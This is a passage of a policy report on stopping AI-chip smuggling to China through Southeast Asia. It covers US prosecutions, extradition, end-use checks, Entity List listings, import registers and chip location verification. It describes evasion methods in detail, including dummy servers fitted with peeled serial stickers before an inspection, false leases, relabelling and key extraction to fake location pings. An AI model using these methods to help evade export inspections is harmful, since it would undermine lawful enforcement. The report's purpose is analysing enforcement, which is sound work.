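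| Put a company on the Entity List | Nothing | Immediate once BIS acts, though BIS may take years to act |

### Cases in US courts

Under the Export Control Reform Act, the law behind the licence requirement, prosecutors must prove that the accused broke the rules wilfully, meaning they knew their conduct was unlawful. Prosecutors often add charges of smuggling, conspiracy or money laundering.

If a smuggler bought the chips in the United States, much of the evidence is there. Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang ran ALX Solutions, a small company in California. Prosecutors allege that it made at least 21 shipments to freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*. ALX received payments from companies in Hong Kong and China, including US$1 million from one Chinese company in January 2024, but none from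 the supposed recipients. Agents also found messages on the defendants' phones about sending chips through Malaysia to evade US law. Prosecutors could get all of this evidence without documents from Malaysia or Singapore.

The case of Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, went faster. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reports that he bought or tried to buy US$160.8 million of H100 and H200 chips from a supplier in North Carolina. He had acknowledged in writing that they could not leave the country without a licence, which is strong evidence of wilfulness. In November 2024 he sent the first batch to Singapore, labelled "Computer Servers", and from there it went to Hong Kong. Commerce Department agents stopped another 32 chips in Atlanta in February 2025. Hsu was arrested that May and convicted in November, in what the US attorney called the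 first conviction in an AI diversion case, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). Even so, prosecutors estimate that about US$50 million of chips had already reached China.

In a separate case announced at the same time, an undercover agent watched workers in a New Jersey warehouse replace Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN". Agents seized more than US$30 million of equipment the next day. Prosecutors charged two men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, both in custody in December 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025).

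The main cases are below. The values and routes are allegations except where a defendant has admitted them.

| Defendants and date announced | Alleged value | Transit countries | Charges | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and Yang of ALX Solutions, August 2025 | Tens of millions of dollars | Singapore, Malaysia | Breach of export controls | Arrested; no pleas at the first hearing |
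| Ho, Raymond, Li and Chen, November 2025 | About US$3.9 million received from China | Malaysia, Thailand | Export control and money laundering offences | Arrested |
| Hsu and his company Hao Global, December 2025 | US$160.8 million bought or sought | Singapore, Malaysia | Smuggling and unlawful export | Both pleaded guilty; Hsu's sentencing was due in February 2026 |
| Liaw, Chang and Sun, March 2026 | US$2.5 billion bought, of which at least US$510 million diverted | Taiwan and an unnamed Southeast Asian country | Conspiracy to breach export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang is at large |
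| Lui of Earthmade Computer, October 2026 | More than US$300 million | Malaysia, Singapore | Conspiracy to breach export controls, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money | Arrested on 1 October 2026 |

Courts may already have sentenced some people in the older cases. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counts 14 defendants in five US prosecutions. It reports guilty pleas, judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence, but it doesn't link the judgments to particular defendants.

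The November 2025 case involved Janford Realtor, a Florida company that never took part in a property deal. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested*, prosecutors say the defendants used the company as a front to buy chips and exported 400 of Nvidia's older A100s. Law enforcement stopped two further exports. The law firm Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *United States Government Steps Up Prosecutions Of Illegal Export Of Supercomputing Technologies* (2025) notes that the defendants were charged under both export control and money laundering laws.

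Greg Lui allegedly told US manufacturers that servers were for buyers in Malaysia and Singapore, where no licence was needed at the time. The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China* reports that one order was for 27 H100 servers at about US$7.6 million. Prosecutors say the conduct took place in 2023 and 2024. He was arrested at least 21 months later.

#### The Supermicro case

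The largest case shows how much of a smuggling network can stay beyond the reach of US authorities. Agents arrested Wally Liaw, Supermicro's co-founder, and Willy Sun, a Taiwanese contractor, in California. Steven Chang, a former manager in Supermicro's Taiwan office, lives in Taiwan and has not appeared in court. He is not the Nvidia manager of the same surname in the Keelung case. Executives of the Southeast Asian company that bought the servers allegedly helped prepare the false documents, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. The indictment does not charge any of them.

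Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His plea counts as a conviction, but the court will not sentence him until September 2027. Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that his lawyer declined to comment.

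Sun's plea agreement requires him to give information and testimony if prosecutors want it, according to EconoTimes. Liaw is due in court in May 2027, and prosecutors in his case need to prove who gave the orders. Sun may be able to tell them, but like Lu in the Keelung case, he has a motive to blame others.

Supermicro is not a defendant and says the three men deceived it. It announced that an outside law firm has since finished an internal investigation for its independent directors. The company said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme.

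### Extradition

The United States is unlikely to be able to extradite Chang, because it has no extradition treaty with Taiwan and Taiwanese law forbids handing over Taiwanese citizens. US prosecutors could instead send their evidence to Taiwan under a 2002 agreement on legal assistance and ask prosecutors there to charge him, or they could wait for him to travel. They were able to arrest Sun, who is also a Taiwanese citizen, because he was in California.

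Malaysia and Singapore both have extradition treaties with the United States. A US request normally requires dual criminality, which means the conduct must be a crime in both countries. The offences don't need the same name, but a local judge has to find that the suspect's acts would have been criminal under local law.

The weapons test in Malaysian law could therefore block the extradition of a forwarder in Johor who had declared his servers honestly. US prosecutors would have a better chance if he had lied on a form, because they could request his extradition on a fraud charge. But extradition treaties usually allow a trial only for the offences that the sending country approved, so prosecutors might have to leave out the export charge. Adding AI chips to Malaysia's control list would help with both extradition and seizures.

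In October 2011, Singapore police arrested four people at the request of the United States, which accused them over exports of military antennas and shipments of radio modules to Iran. The High Court allowed the extradition of the two men in the antenna case, who arrived in the United States 14 months after their arrest. It released the other two because it found that the allegations against them did not amount to an extraditable offence. One of those two, Lim Yong Nam, later travelled to Indonesia, where police arrested him in 2014. Indonesia extradited him in 2016, and a US court sentenced him to 40 months in prison in 2017.

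Extradition can also cause political trouble for the country that makes the arrest. In December 2018, Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer, at the request of the US, which accused her of lying to a bank about business in Iran. A Canadian judge ruled that lying to a bank would have been a crime in Canada too, even though Canada had no matching sanctions on Iran. Meng was still fighting extradition almost three years later, when US prosecutors reached a deal with her and dropped the request. China had detained two Canadians within days of her arrest, and released them when she went home. A minister in Singapore or Malaysia would surely consider this if the US requested the extradition of a Chinese executive.

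### End-use checks

An end-use check is a visit to confirm that exported goods are where the paperwork puts them. BIS posts export control officers to some US embassies, including the one in Singapore. A check before BIS grants a licence is mainly about whether the buyer is real. After delivery, a check (also called a post-shipment verification) usually works like this:

1. BIS chooses a shipment, for example because of a tip or a large order from an unknown buyer.
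2. The officer arranges the visit with the company and, where necessary, the host government.
3. At the site, the officer compares the goods and their serial numbers with the sales records and asks how the company uses them.
4. BIS decides whether the answers are satisfactory, and may restrict further sales if they are not.

The officer has no police powers abroad and can't force entry, but BIS can put pressure on the host government. Under a policy from October 2022, if a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can start adding the company to its Unverified List, which makes buying US goods harder. After another 60 days, it can start moving the company to the Entity List. This gives a company that depends on future US supplies a reason to want the check to go ahead, but a smuggler who already has the servers can close the company and start another.

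Arranging a visit also gives the company warning. On joint visits, such as the inspection of Megaspeed's sites by Singapore police and Commerce agents, local officers can use their own legal powers to preserve records if they suspect an offence, and they might arrive unannounced.

#### A customer missing from its address

In the ALX case, US officials in Singapore found that a declared customer was not at its address. This check requires little help from the host government, since an official can look up a company in Singapore's public register and visit the building.

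A customer's absence from its address doesn't prove diversion by itself. The company may have moved, and many small Singapore companies register at the office of the accountant or secretary who files their papers. The absence also doesn't show where the chips went. In the ALX case, though, it is consistent with the payment records, and a company that is missing from its address and has never paid for its goods is probably not a real customer.

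The alleged exports ran from October 2022 to July 2025, according to Freifeld's Reuters report. An address check before the first shipment could have prevented many later ones, but BIS had no routine occasion to check until the November 2026 licence rule.

#### The count of 2,107 servers

Supermicro's compliance team, not US inspectors, recorded the count of 2,107 servers in the Supermicro case during an audit in August 2025, according to EconoTimes. Prosecutors allege that the auditors were looking at non-working copies because the real servers had already gone to China.

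The compliance team put holds on shipments as the buyer's orders grew, according to Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases so that the buyer appeared to have enough data-centre space.

The Commerce Department carried out its own inspection in December 2025. Before the visit, Sun and another broker set up some of the same dummies at the buyer's warehouse. They loosened labels and serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moved them to the dummies and their boxes. Surveillance cameras filmed the work on 18 December, EconoTimes reports, and Sun then answered the US officer's questions while posing as an assistant from the buyer's law firm.

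It is unclear from the published accounts whether the officer noticed anything wrong. They do show that an inspector who counted boxes and read labels could have matched every serial number to Supermicro's sales records without seeing a real server. The video is much better evidence of deception than the count. It may also have made the prosecution easier, because dishonesty is simpler to prove with footage of somebody swapping stickers before a federal inspection than by tracing a server to Shenzhen.

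An inspector could have exposed the dummies by choosing boxes at random and switching on the machines inside. A non-working copy won't start, and a real server's software can report the serial numbers of its chips. An inspector wouldn't need to test all 2,107. If one server in ten is a dummy, the chance of testing *n* servers at random and finding no dummy is about 0.9 to the power of *n*:

0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.05

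If a tenth of the servers were dummies, 29 tests would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If half were dummies, five tests would give a 97% chance. If all the real servers were gone, as prosecutors allege, one test would be enough. The inspector has to choose the boxes, because a smuggler who knows which ones will be tested could pass with only a few real servers. The inspector also needs a technician and a power supply that can run an eight-chip H100 server, which draws about 10 kilowatts at full load.

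The idle servers were a warning sign because storing them would be expensive. At US$300,000 each, 2,107 servers would be worth about US$632 million. If they lost 30% of their value in a year, keeping them in a warehouse would cost the owner more than US$500,000 a day. Construction delays can leave an honest buyer with idle servers, but that buyer should have a real lease, a power contract and a move-in date. Officials in the transit country can often check these more easily than a visiting US investigator can, by asking the landlord and the electricity company.

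Better inspections would still have come too late for many of the servers. Prosecutors allege that the US$510 million of shipments took place between late April and mid-May 2025, three months before the company's audit and seven months before the US inspection. By then, an inspector could do little more than stop the next order and collect evidence about the earlier ones.

### Putting Megaspeed on the Entity List

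On 23 November 2026, BIS added Megaspeed and six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. By default, BIS now refuses licences to send them goods under US jurisdiction. The rule took effect when the government released it for public inspection, two days before formal publication, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026).

#### Why listing is easier than prosecution

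Prosecutors would have to prove Megaspeed's guilt to a jury beyond reasonable doubt to convict it. A committee of US officials could add it to the Entity List by majority vote, with only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that it has acted against US security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. The company would get no trial and usually no warning. It could ask to be removed afterwards, but the committee would have to agree unanimously, and US law sharply limits court review of export control decisions.

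A listing is therefore weak evidence that a company has committed a crime. Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens* makes the same point about Megaspeed.

The listing of Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, shows how much wider this test is. Apex lent money to Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, which pledged its entire business as security, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Speedmatrix had assets of about US$2.1 billion at the end of 2024. If it failed to repay, Apex might be able to claim some of its servers, so a US official could see a risk even if nobody had diverted anything. Alibaba calls the listing "erroneous", saying that Apex has never diverted restricted chips. That may be true, but the committee doesn't have to find past diversion, whereas a criminal court could not convict Apex merely because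 it might take over a borrower's servers.

#### How quickly it worked

US authorities began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list in June 2025. BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List 17 months later, ten days after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly complained about the delay. BIS had added nobody else to the list since October 2025. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, said the Commerce Department still had to explain "why this took so long".

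A listing can take effect in a day, but no court sets its timetable, so officials can delay it for political reasons. They may also have held back to avoid alerting suspects or disturbing the ongoing criminal investigation. A Malaysian or Singaporean minister deciding whether to license a company or give it land for a data centre can't safely assume that Washington trusts the company just because it isn't on the list.

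#### What the listing changes

The November licence rule already required Megaspeed to get a licence for advanced AI chips in Malaysia and Singapore. The main change is that BIS now presumes it will refuse an application, instead of deciding case by case. The listing also covers other goods under US jurisdiction, which could include US-made spare parts, and it applies wherever Megaspeed takes delivery.

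Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, argues that the listing will have almost no effect on Megaspeed's access to Nvidia chips because BIS left out a "Footnote 4" designation. That designation extends US jurisdiction to more foreign-made products bound for a listed company, and TSMC makes most of Nvidia's processors in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says the worldwide foreign direct product rule for advanced AI chips already covers these processors. That is true of the most powerful chips, which matter most here, but McGuire's objection holds for foreign-made processors below the advanced-chip thresholds. BIS could close that gap by adding the designation.

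The listing doesn't take away the chips Megaspeed already has or create an offence in Malaysia or Singapore. But a Malaysian exporter who wanted to send chips to a listed company abroad probably couldn't get the BIS licence that MITI may ask for.

#### Replacement companies

The owners of a listed company can start another, just as the owners of a convicted one can. BIS listed Swiftdata, Megaspeed's owner, as well as Speedmatrix, which makes it harder to carry on through the same group, but BIS can't list a company that doesn't exist yet.

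In Malaysia, Singapore and the other three countries covered by the November rule, a replacement company without a US parent would need its own licence, so BIS could check the application for directors, addresses and lenders it recognises. A company in Vietnam or the Philippines might not face this review. Company registries in transit countries could tell BIS when the people behind a listed company register a new one. The registries would need legal authority to share anything that isn't already public, and the real owners might still hide behind a relative or an employee.

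### Rewards for whistleblowers

The Singapore investigation began with an anonymous tip. Someone who has packed the crates or copied the false leases can tell investigators things that customs records don't contain. In April 2025, US Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act to reward such tips. Under the bill, a whistleblower whose tip led to a large fine would receive between 10% and 30% of what the government collected.

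The rewards could be large. BIS can impose a civil penalty of up to twice the value of a transaction. For the twenty servers in the earlier example, worth US$6 million, the maximum penalty would be US$12 million. The reward on that penalty would be between US$1.2 million and US$3.6 million, which might be more than a warehouse worker in Johor earns in a lifetime.

The weakness is that whistleblowers are paid only after the government collects the fine. The US attorney in Hsu's case described Hao Global as a shell company with "virtually no assets", and a whistleblower would receive little or nothing from a fine on such a company. The incentive would be strongest for employees of large manufacturers, distributors and cloud companies, which can pay their fines. The allegations in the Supermicro and Keelung cases suggest that those employees may also know the most. A fixed payment for any tip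 that led to a seizure would give people inside small forwarding companies a stronger incentive to report, though it would cost public money and attract more false reports.

A whistleblower in a transit country would also need legal protection in that country. Malaysia's whistleblower law protects people who report to Malaysian enforcement agencies, so a worker who went only to BIS could lose their job or face a claim for breach of confidence. Malaysia could extend the protection to people who report to foreign authorities about chips, but it would probably prefer to receive the reports first, because its customs officers can seize a crate that is still in the country, while BIS would have to ask them to do it.

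The bill does not appear to have become law by early December 2026, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027. The US Treasury already pays for tips about money laundering and sanctions violations. Somebody who reports chip smuggling might qualify for a reward if the payments broke those laws, but can't count on one for exposing the export itself.

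## Keeping track of chips after import

Malaysia requires a permit to take AI chips out of the country but not to bring them in. If a company imports twenty servers, declares them truthfully and installs them in Johor, no Malaysian agency has to record where they are or check on them later, so customs can catch an illegal re-export only by spotting the servers on their way out. If officials had a record of what came in, they could ask the owner to show them the servers at any time.

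### Why Malaysia doesn't know who has the chips

On 1 December 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." He has asked the United States for a list of companies that import Nvidia's AI chips, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Officials would use it to build a registry and monitor whether the equipment later leaves Malaysia. CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* reports that Johari questioned how Washington could expect enforcement without the list.

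Johari probably meant that customs can't easily pick out AI servers in its import records, because they share a tariff code with ordinary servers. Every declaration names an importer, however, so customs could draw up a rough list of AI server importers without waiting for Washington. An AI server is worth about seven times as much per kilogram as an ordinary one, so officials could search past declarations for servers worth more than, say, US$1,000 a kilogram and ask each importer what it bought. The search would miss misdescribed goods, and some of the importers listed would be freight forwarders.

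A US list would be more complete for new shipments than for old ones. Since 19 November, BIS has been due to receive buyers' names through licence applications and monthly reports from suppliers. Most earlier shipments to Malaysia needed no licence, so BIS would have to ask Nvidia and the server makers, whose records may show only the first buyer. US law also keeps licence information confidential unless the commerce secretary decides that releasing it is in the national interest.

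### The planned disclosure law

Johari said on 12 November that Malaysia would require data centres by law to disclose who operates them, where they are, how much electricity they use and how many graphics processing units (GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI) they import. The government would have a manageable number of sites to ask, since Malaysia has approved 117 data-centre projects and 55 have begun operating (The Vanguard USA, 2026).

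He later said that operators would have to declare only GPUs under US export controls, The Straits Times reports. This saves them from listing ordinary graphics cards, but a change in the US rules could change what a Malaysian company has to report. Malaysia could avoid this by using the performance thresholds in its own 2025 directive.

Some press reports describe the planned disclosure law as separate from the Digital Infrastructure (Data Centre) Bill, which the Digital Ministry is drafting and expects to bring to parliament in 2027. Others discuss the two together, as though the bill would contain the disclosure rules. The law is probably separate, because the reports that describe it that way are more explicit, but the government has given no date for it. If the rules are part of the bill, they will have no legal force before 2027.

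Meanwhile, the ministry is gathering information about data centres' customers to understand how the US limit on renting chips to Chinese companies will affect Malaysia. In late November it still had no details of customers based in China. The Straits Times cites industry estimates that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. The newspaper also reports that Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, said the lack of data was understandable because operators had not previously had to disclose it and most have confidentiality agreements with their clients.

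Tan also pointed to colocation, where the data centre provides the building and power while tenants bring their own servers. The operator may not know who ultimately uses a tenant's servers or which chips they contain. A law that requires only the operator to report would therefore produce poor counts at these sites, so the server's owner should have to report too.

Malaysia's government also has to decide who can see the data. Johari's registry would be public, according to The Straits Times, while Tan wants a secure and confidential system. A public registry would let journalists and suppliers spot false entries, but it would also show thieves where millions of dollars of equipment is kept. The government could publish each company's totals and restrict addresses and serial numbers to officials.

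### The Speedmatrix review

Malaysia's lack of import records makes it hard to check on Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. Megaspeed reportedly bought US$4.8 billion of Nvidia chips between June 2024 and February 2026, allegedly for data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia, according to Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin*. Malaysian officials want to know whether any of the chips Speedmatrix imported have since left the country.

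Johari's account of this work changed during November. On the 10th, he said Speedmatrix was not under investigation because there was no credible evidence or formal foreign request, The Straits Times reports. Two days later, he said the government did not plan to open an investigation, although according to some accounts of the same remarks, he promised to review whether the company had re-exported chips. On the 13th, his ministry announced that it was working with customs on that question. The ministry said it "has never cleared" Megaspeed or Speedmatrix, according to CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion*. By late November, Johari was saying that verification was under way.

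On 14 November, the home minister, Saifuddin Nasution Ismail, said police had been investigating since April 2025 whether smugglers used Malaysia as a transit hub for Nvidia chips. Johari's ministry was leading the investigation, with customs, the central bank and the tax authority also taking part. Malaysiakini notes that Saifuddin did not say whether Speedmatrix was a target. Johari may therefore have been right that nobody was investigating that company specifically, but his first answer gave little hint that his ministry had been leading a wider investigation for 19 months.

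Megaspeed has cited inspections by Malaysian officials in its defence, but the ministry said its visits to data centres where Speedmatrix is a tenant were part of regular monitoring. Megaspeed has promised a census of its chips but hasn't disclosed how many it owns or which models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

Even if officials find that chips left Malaysia, an exporter that declared them honestly may not have broken Malaysian law. Megaspeed's reported purchases began about 13 months before the permit rule, so chips could have left before the rule applied. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said on 13 November that there was no indication that Megaspeed had moved chips out of Malaysia. Without a register of imports, his statement is weak evidence that no chips had left.

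### What Singapore tracks

The Straits Times reports that Singapore says it tracks the advanced chips in its own data centres. Outsiders can't easily check this claim, but it is plausible because few of the chips Nvidia bills to Singapore arrive there.

Tracking chips inside Singapore doesn't help with those that only pass through or never arrive. Singapore's re-exports of integrated circuits rose 73.1% in the year to October 2026, according to The Business Times' *Singapore can manage impact of US chip curbs on transhipments*, though most chips in that category are not AI chips. Singapore's records of a server end when it crosses into Johor, and Malaysia has no register to continue them.

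### Import registration

An import register shows only that someone reported a chip to the government. It is useful mainly because inspectors can count a company's chips against it, and the company then has to explain any shortfall.

Malaysia may be able to set up a register of AI servers without waiting for a data-centre law. The Strategic Trade Act doesn't cover imports, but section 31 of the Customs Act lets the finance minister prohibit the import of goods "either absolutely or conditionally" by order. The minister could therefore make registration a condition of importing an AI server. The form would need to include the model, serial numbers, owner and address, and the owner would have to report any later sale or move. Without those updates, a company that lawfully sold its servers to another company nearby would appear to have smuggled them.

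A smuggler can avoid the register by declaring the servers as computer parts when importing them, but customs could prosecute that false declaration without showing where the chips were going. A front company that registers its servers honestly and then disappears with them is harder to stop, because officials would know which servers were missing but would have nobody to question.

### Serial numbers

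With serial numbers on file, an inspector can tell whether the twenty servers in a room are the same twenty that arrived. The records would also help after a seizure. If Malaysia had recorded serial numbers at import, customs could have looked up the 102 servers it seized at Kuala Lumpur airport and learned who had brought them in or that nobody had registered them.

The number on a sticker is weak evidence of which chip is present because stickers can be moved, as allegedly happened in the Supermicro case. A number that software reads from the chip is better evidence. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips also contain a unique secret key, which can't be peeled off and put on a dummy like a sticker. The chip can use this key to sign a message, which proves that the message came from that particular genuine chip.

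Serial numbers don't show where a missing server went. Serial number records also become outdated as technicians replace faulty boards, so inspectors should expect some mismatches even at a site that follows the rules.

### Site inspections

A site inspection can show that machines were present and working on the day of the visit. Malaysian inspectors could visit more often than the US officials who carry out end-use checks, and could enter without notice if a disclosure law allowed it.

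Inspectors would have to make sure that a company with two data centres didn't show them the same servers twice. They could do this by visiting both sites on the same day or by comparing serial numbers from the two visits. Catching sales between visits is harder. If inspectors come every January, a company can sell its servers in February and have eleven months before anyone notices. Random visits make such a sale riskier, but the servers could still be in China before the next one.

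### Electricity records

Electricity use is harder to fake than a form because the utility has its own meter. But Tom's Hardware, cited by The Vanguard USA, argues that it is "virtually impossible" to work out the number of AI chips at a site from power use alone.

Take a data centre that draws 10 megawatts on average. If cooling and other overheads mean that the site needs 1.25 watts for every watt its computers use, the computers get:

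10,000 kW ÷ 1.25 = 8,000 kW

The number of AI chips estimated from a facility's power draw depends on which servers it houses and how heavily they are used. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, and one with B300 chips draws about 14. The table uses an assumed average of 5 kilowatts for a lightly used H100 server.

| What the data centre contains | AI servers | AI chips |
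|---|---|---|
| H100 servers at full load | 800 | 6,400 |
| Lightly used H100 servers | 1,600 | 12,800 |
| B300 servers at full load | 571 | 4,568 |
| H100 servers at full load, plus ordinary servers that use half the power | 400 | 3,200 |

The electricity bill would be the same in all four cases, although the highest chip count is four times the lowest. Knowing the chip model wouldn't be enough to work out the number of chips from the bill. A company running 800 H100 servers at light load can draw as much power as one that runs 400 at full load and has sold the other 400 to China.

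Power data is better at showing that a claim is impossible. A site with a 1-megawatt connection can't be running 800 H100 servers at full load. Power data could also reveal very large gaps. If the roughly 50,000 processors missing from Nvidia's count at Megaspeed were H100s running at full load, they would need about 78 megawatts, assuming the same overhead, and a utility would almost certainly notice that. But Speedmatrix is a tenant, and the utility's meter may cover a whole building, so officials would need the landlord's readings for each tenant.

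Malaysia also plans to charge data centres for electricity capacity that they reserve but don't use. Johari gave the example of a site that books 100 megawatts, uses 50 and pays for all 100. This would make it more expensive for companies to reserve power for servers they never intend to install.

### Location verification

A chip could also help prove its location. In a method engineers call a ping, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number over the internet. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long the reply took. The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

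The reply time limits how far away the chip can be. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways, so:

maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

For a trusted server in Singapore, this gives:

| Round-trip time | Maximum distance | What the reply shows |
|---|---|---|
| 2 milliseconds | 200 km | The chip is in Singapore, southern Malaysia or a nearby part of Indonesia |
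| 12 milliseconds | 1,200 km | The chip could be in several South-east Asian countries but not in China |
| 30 milliseconds | 3,000 km | The chip could be in Johor on a slow connection or in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away |

The distance is a maximum because cables don't run in straight lines and network equipment adds delay. Each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to that maximum. The chip also takes time to compute its signature. The server can subtract that time, but if it subtracts too much, a distant chip could pass the test.

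These errors matter less when the nearest forbidden destination is far away. A 12-millisecond reply cannot distinguish Malaysia from southern Vietnam, but it rules out China. A trusted server in Hanoi, about 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, would need a reply within about 1.5 milliseconds to show that the chip wasn't in China.

A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer, because the signal can't travel faster than light. The more serious attack is to extract the chip's secret key, which would let a computer in Johor send quick, correctly signed replies while the real chip worked in Shenzhen. A smuggler could also keep the chip offline to hide its location. Even then, if twenty servers in Johor stopped replying at the same moment and the system's operator told customs, officers could look for twenty heavy crates at the airport that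 week, although the servers might just be down for repairs.

Location verification doesn't show who is using a chip. Jacob Helberg of the US State Department said on 1 December that knowing where a chip is "answers only half the question", because someone may be using it from the other side of the world, The Straits Times reports. For example, a Chinese company could rent a chip that never leaves Johor, and the chip would still pass every location check.

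#### Security and privacy objections

A location check adds software that has to communicate with outside systems, and attackers could exploit a flaw in it. Customers outside the United States also worry that the US government could turn a tracking system into a way to disable chips remotely. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in its H20 chip, but Nvidia denied that its chips had any.

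The privacy objection is that regular pings could reveal where a company keeps its chips and when it turns them on, which could help a competitor or foreign government learn about its plans. This problem looks easier to solve than the security one, because a delay test doesn't need to see the customer's data and the system could report only whether the chip had passed the test for its declared country. Letting outside experts inspect the software would help with both objections, but it wouldn't reassure a customer who distrusts the US government's future intentions.

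### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is close to requiring some form of location check on chips. Members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for decades, so the act is likely to become law, but it had not by 5 December.

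Eastland reports that the text changed little during the final negotiations, so the March version is probably a good guide. The commerce secretary would have one year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to show reliably, as far as practicable, whether somebody had diverted the chip.

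The act's term "mechanism" covers much more than pings. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that regular audits of the buyer's site would count. A company's own statement about where its chips are would also count, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, and its choice may matter more than the passage of the act, because a smuggler willing to sign a false end-user form would also lie in a location statement.

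Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, argues that the text should require random or short-notice audits instead of "periodic" ones. She is right that a predictable audit is easy to prepare for, but the text doesn't forbid surprise visits, so the Commerce Department could require them in its rules.

The act would do little about chips that have already reached China, since their owners won't install new software voluntarily. It also wouldn't let anyone disable a diverted chip, as Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) notes. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the act, plans to propose that power next year in a bill that would require a licence to run an advanced chip. Each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. The bill would give foreign customers a much better reason to worry that their chips could be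 disabled.

#### What Nvidia has in place

The Semiconductor Industry Association and its largest member, Nvidia, appear to disagree about whether tracking is feasible. In March 2026 the association called the act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. He admits they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm his account.

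An existing Nvidia product partly supports Foster's view. In December 2025, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in, according to Infobae, but did not say whether it would work against smuggling. A chip is much harder to locate when its owner is trying to hide it, and a smuggler has no reason to install the tool.

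Nvidia also requires its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49% of the services they offer, according to The Straits Times. The Vanguard USA describes the limit as 49% of new business, which would be looser for a partner that already has many Chinese customers. Either way, the limit concerns who rents the chips and relies on partners to report honestly.

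A ping system would be the cheapest of the act's options, according to a September study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a US research group, cited by Infobae. Malaysia would benefit only if someone shared the results with it. The parts of the act's March text that Rehman quotes make the US commerce secretary responsible for setting up the checks. If Malaysia wants an alert when servers in Johor stop responding, it should ask for that along with Johari's list of buyers.

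## Staffing enforcement and measuring its results

Registers of imported chips and alerts about servers are useful only if staff can act on them. Inspectors have to visit the registered data centres, and customs officers have to reach the airport in time if, for example, twenty servers in Johor stop responding. The United States publishes detailed figures on its staff and funding for this work, but comparable figures for Malaysia, Singapore and Taiwan are much harder to find.

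### Capacity in the transit countries

MITI's Strategic Trade Secretariat does most of Malaysia's specialist export-control work. According to MITI Malaysia's *Regulatory Updates* (2025), it issues permits, writes guidelines, approves companies' compliance programmes and leads audit and interdiction teams. The ministry's web page *Strategic Trade Secretariat Division* describes these functions but gives no headcount. Staff numbers for the strategic-goods units of Singapore's and Taiwan's customs services are just as hard to find.

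Permit totals give a rough idea of the Secretariat's workload. Its deputy controller, Abd Aziz (2024), in *Malaysia's Regulatory Updates*, gave these figures for approved permits:

| Period | Export | Transshipment | Transit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2,499 | 264 | 88 |
| 2023 | 2,965 | 29 | 3 |
| January to September 2024 | 3,052 | 22 | 6 |

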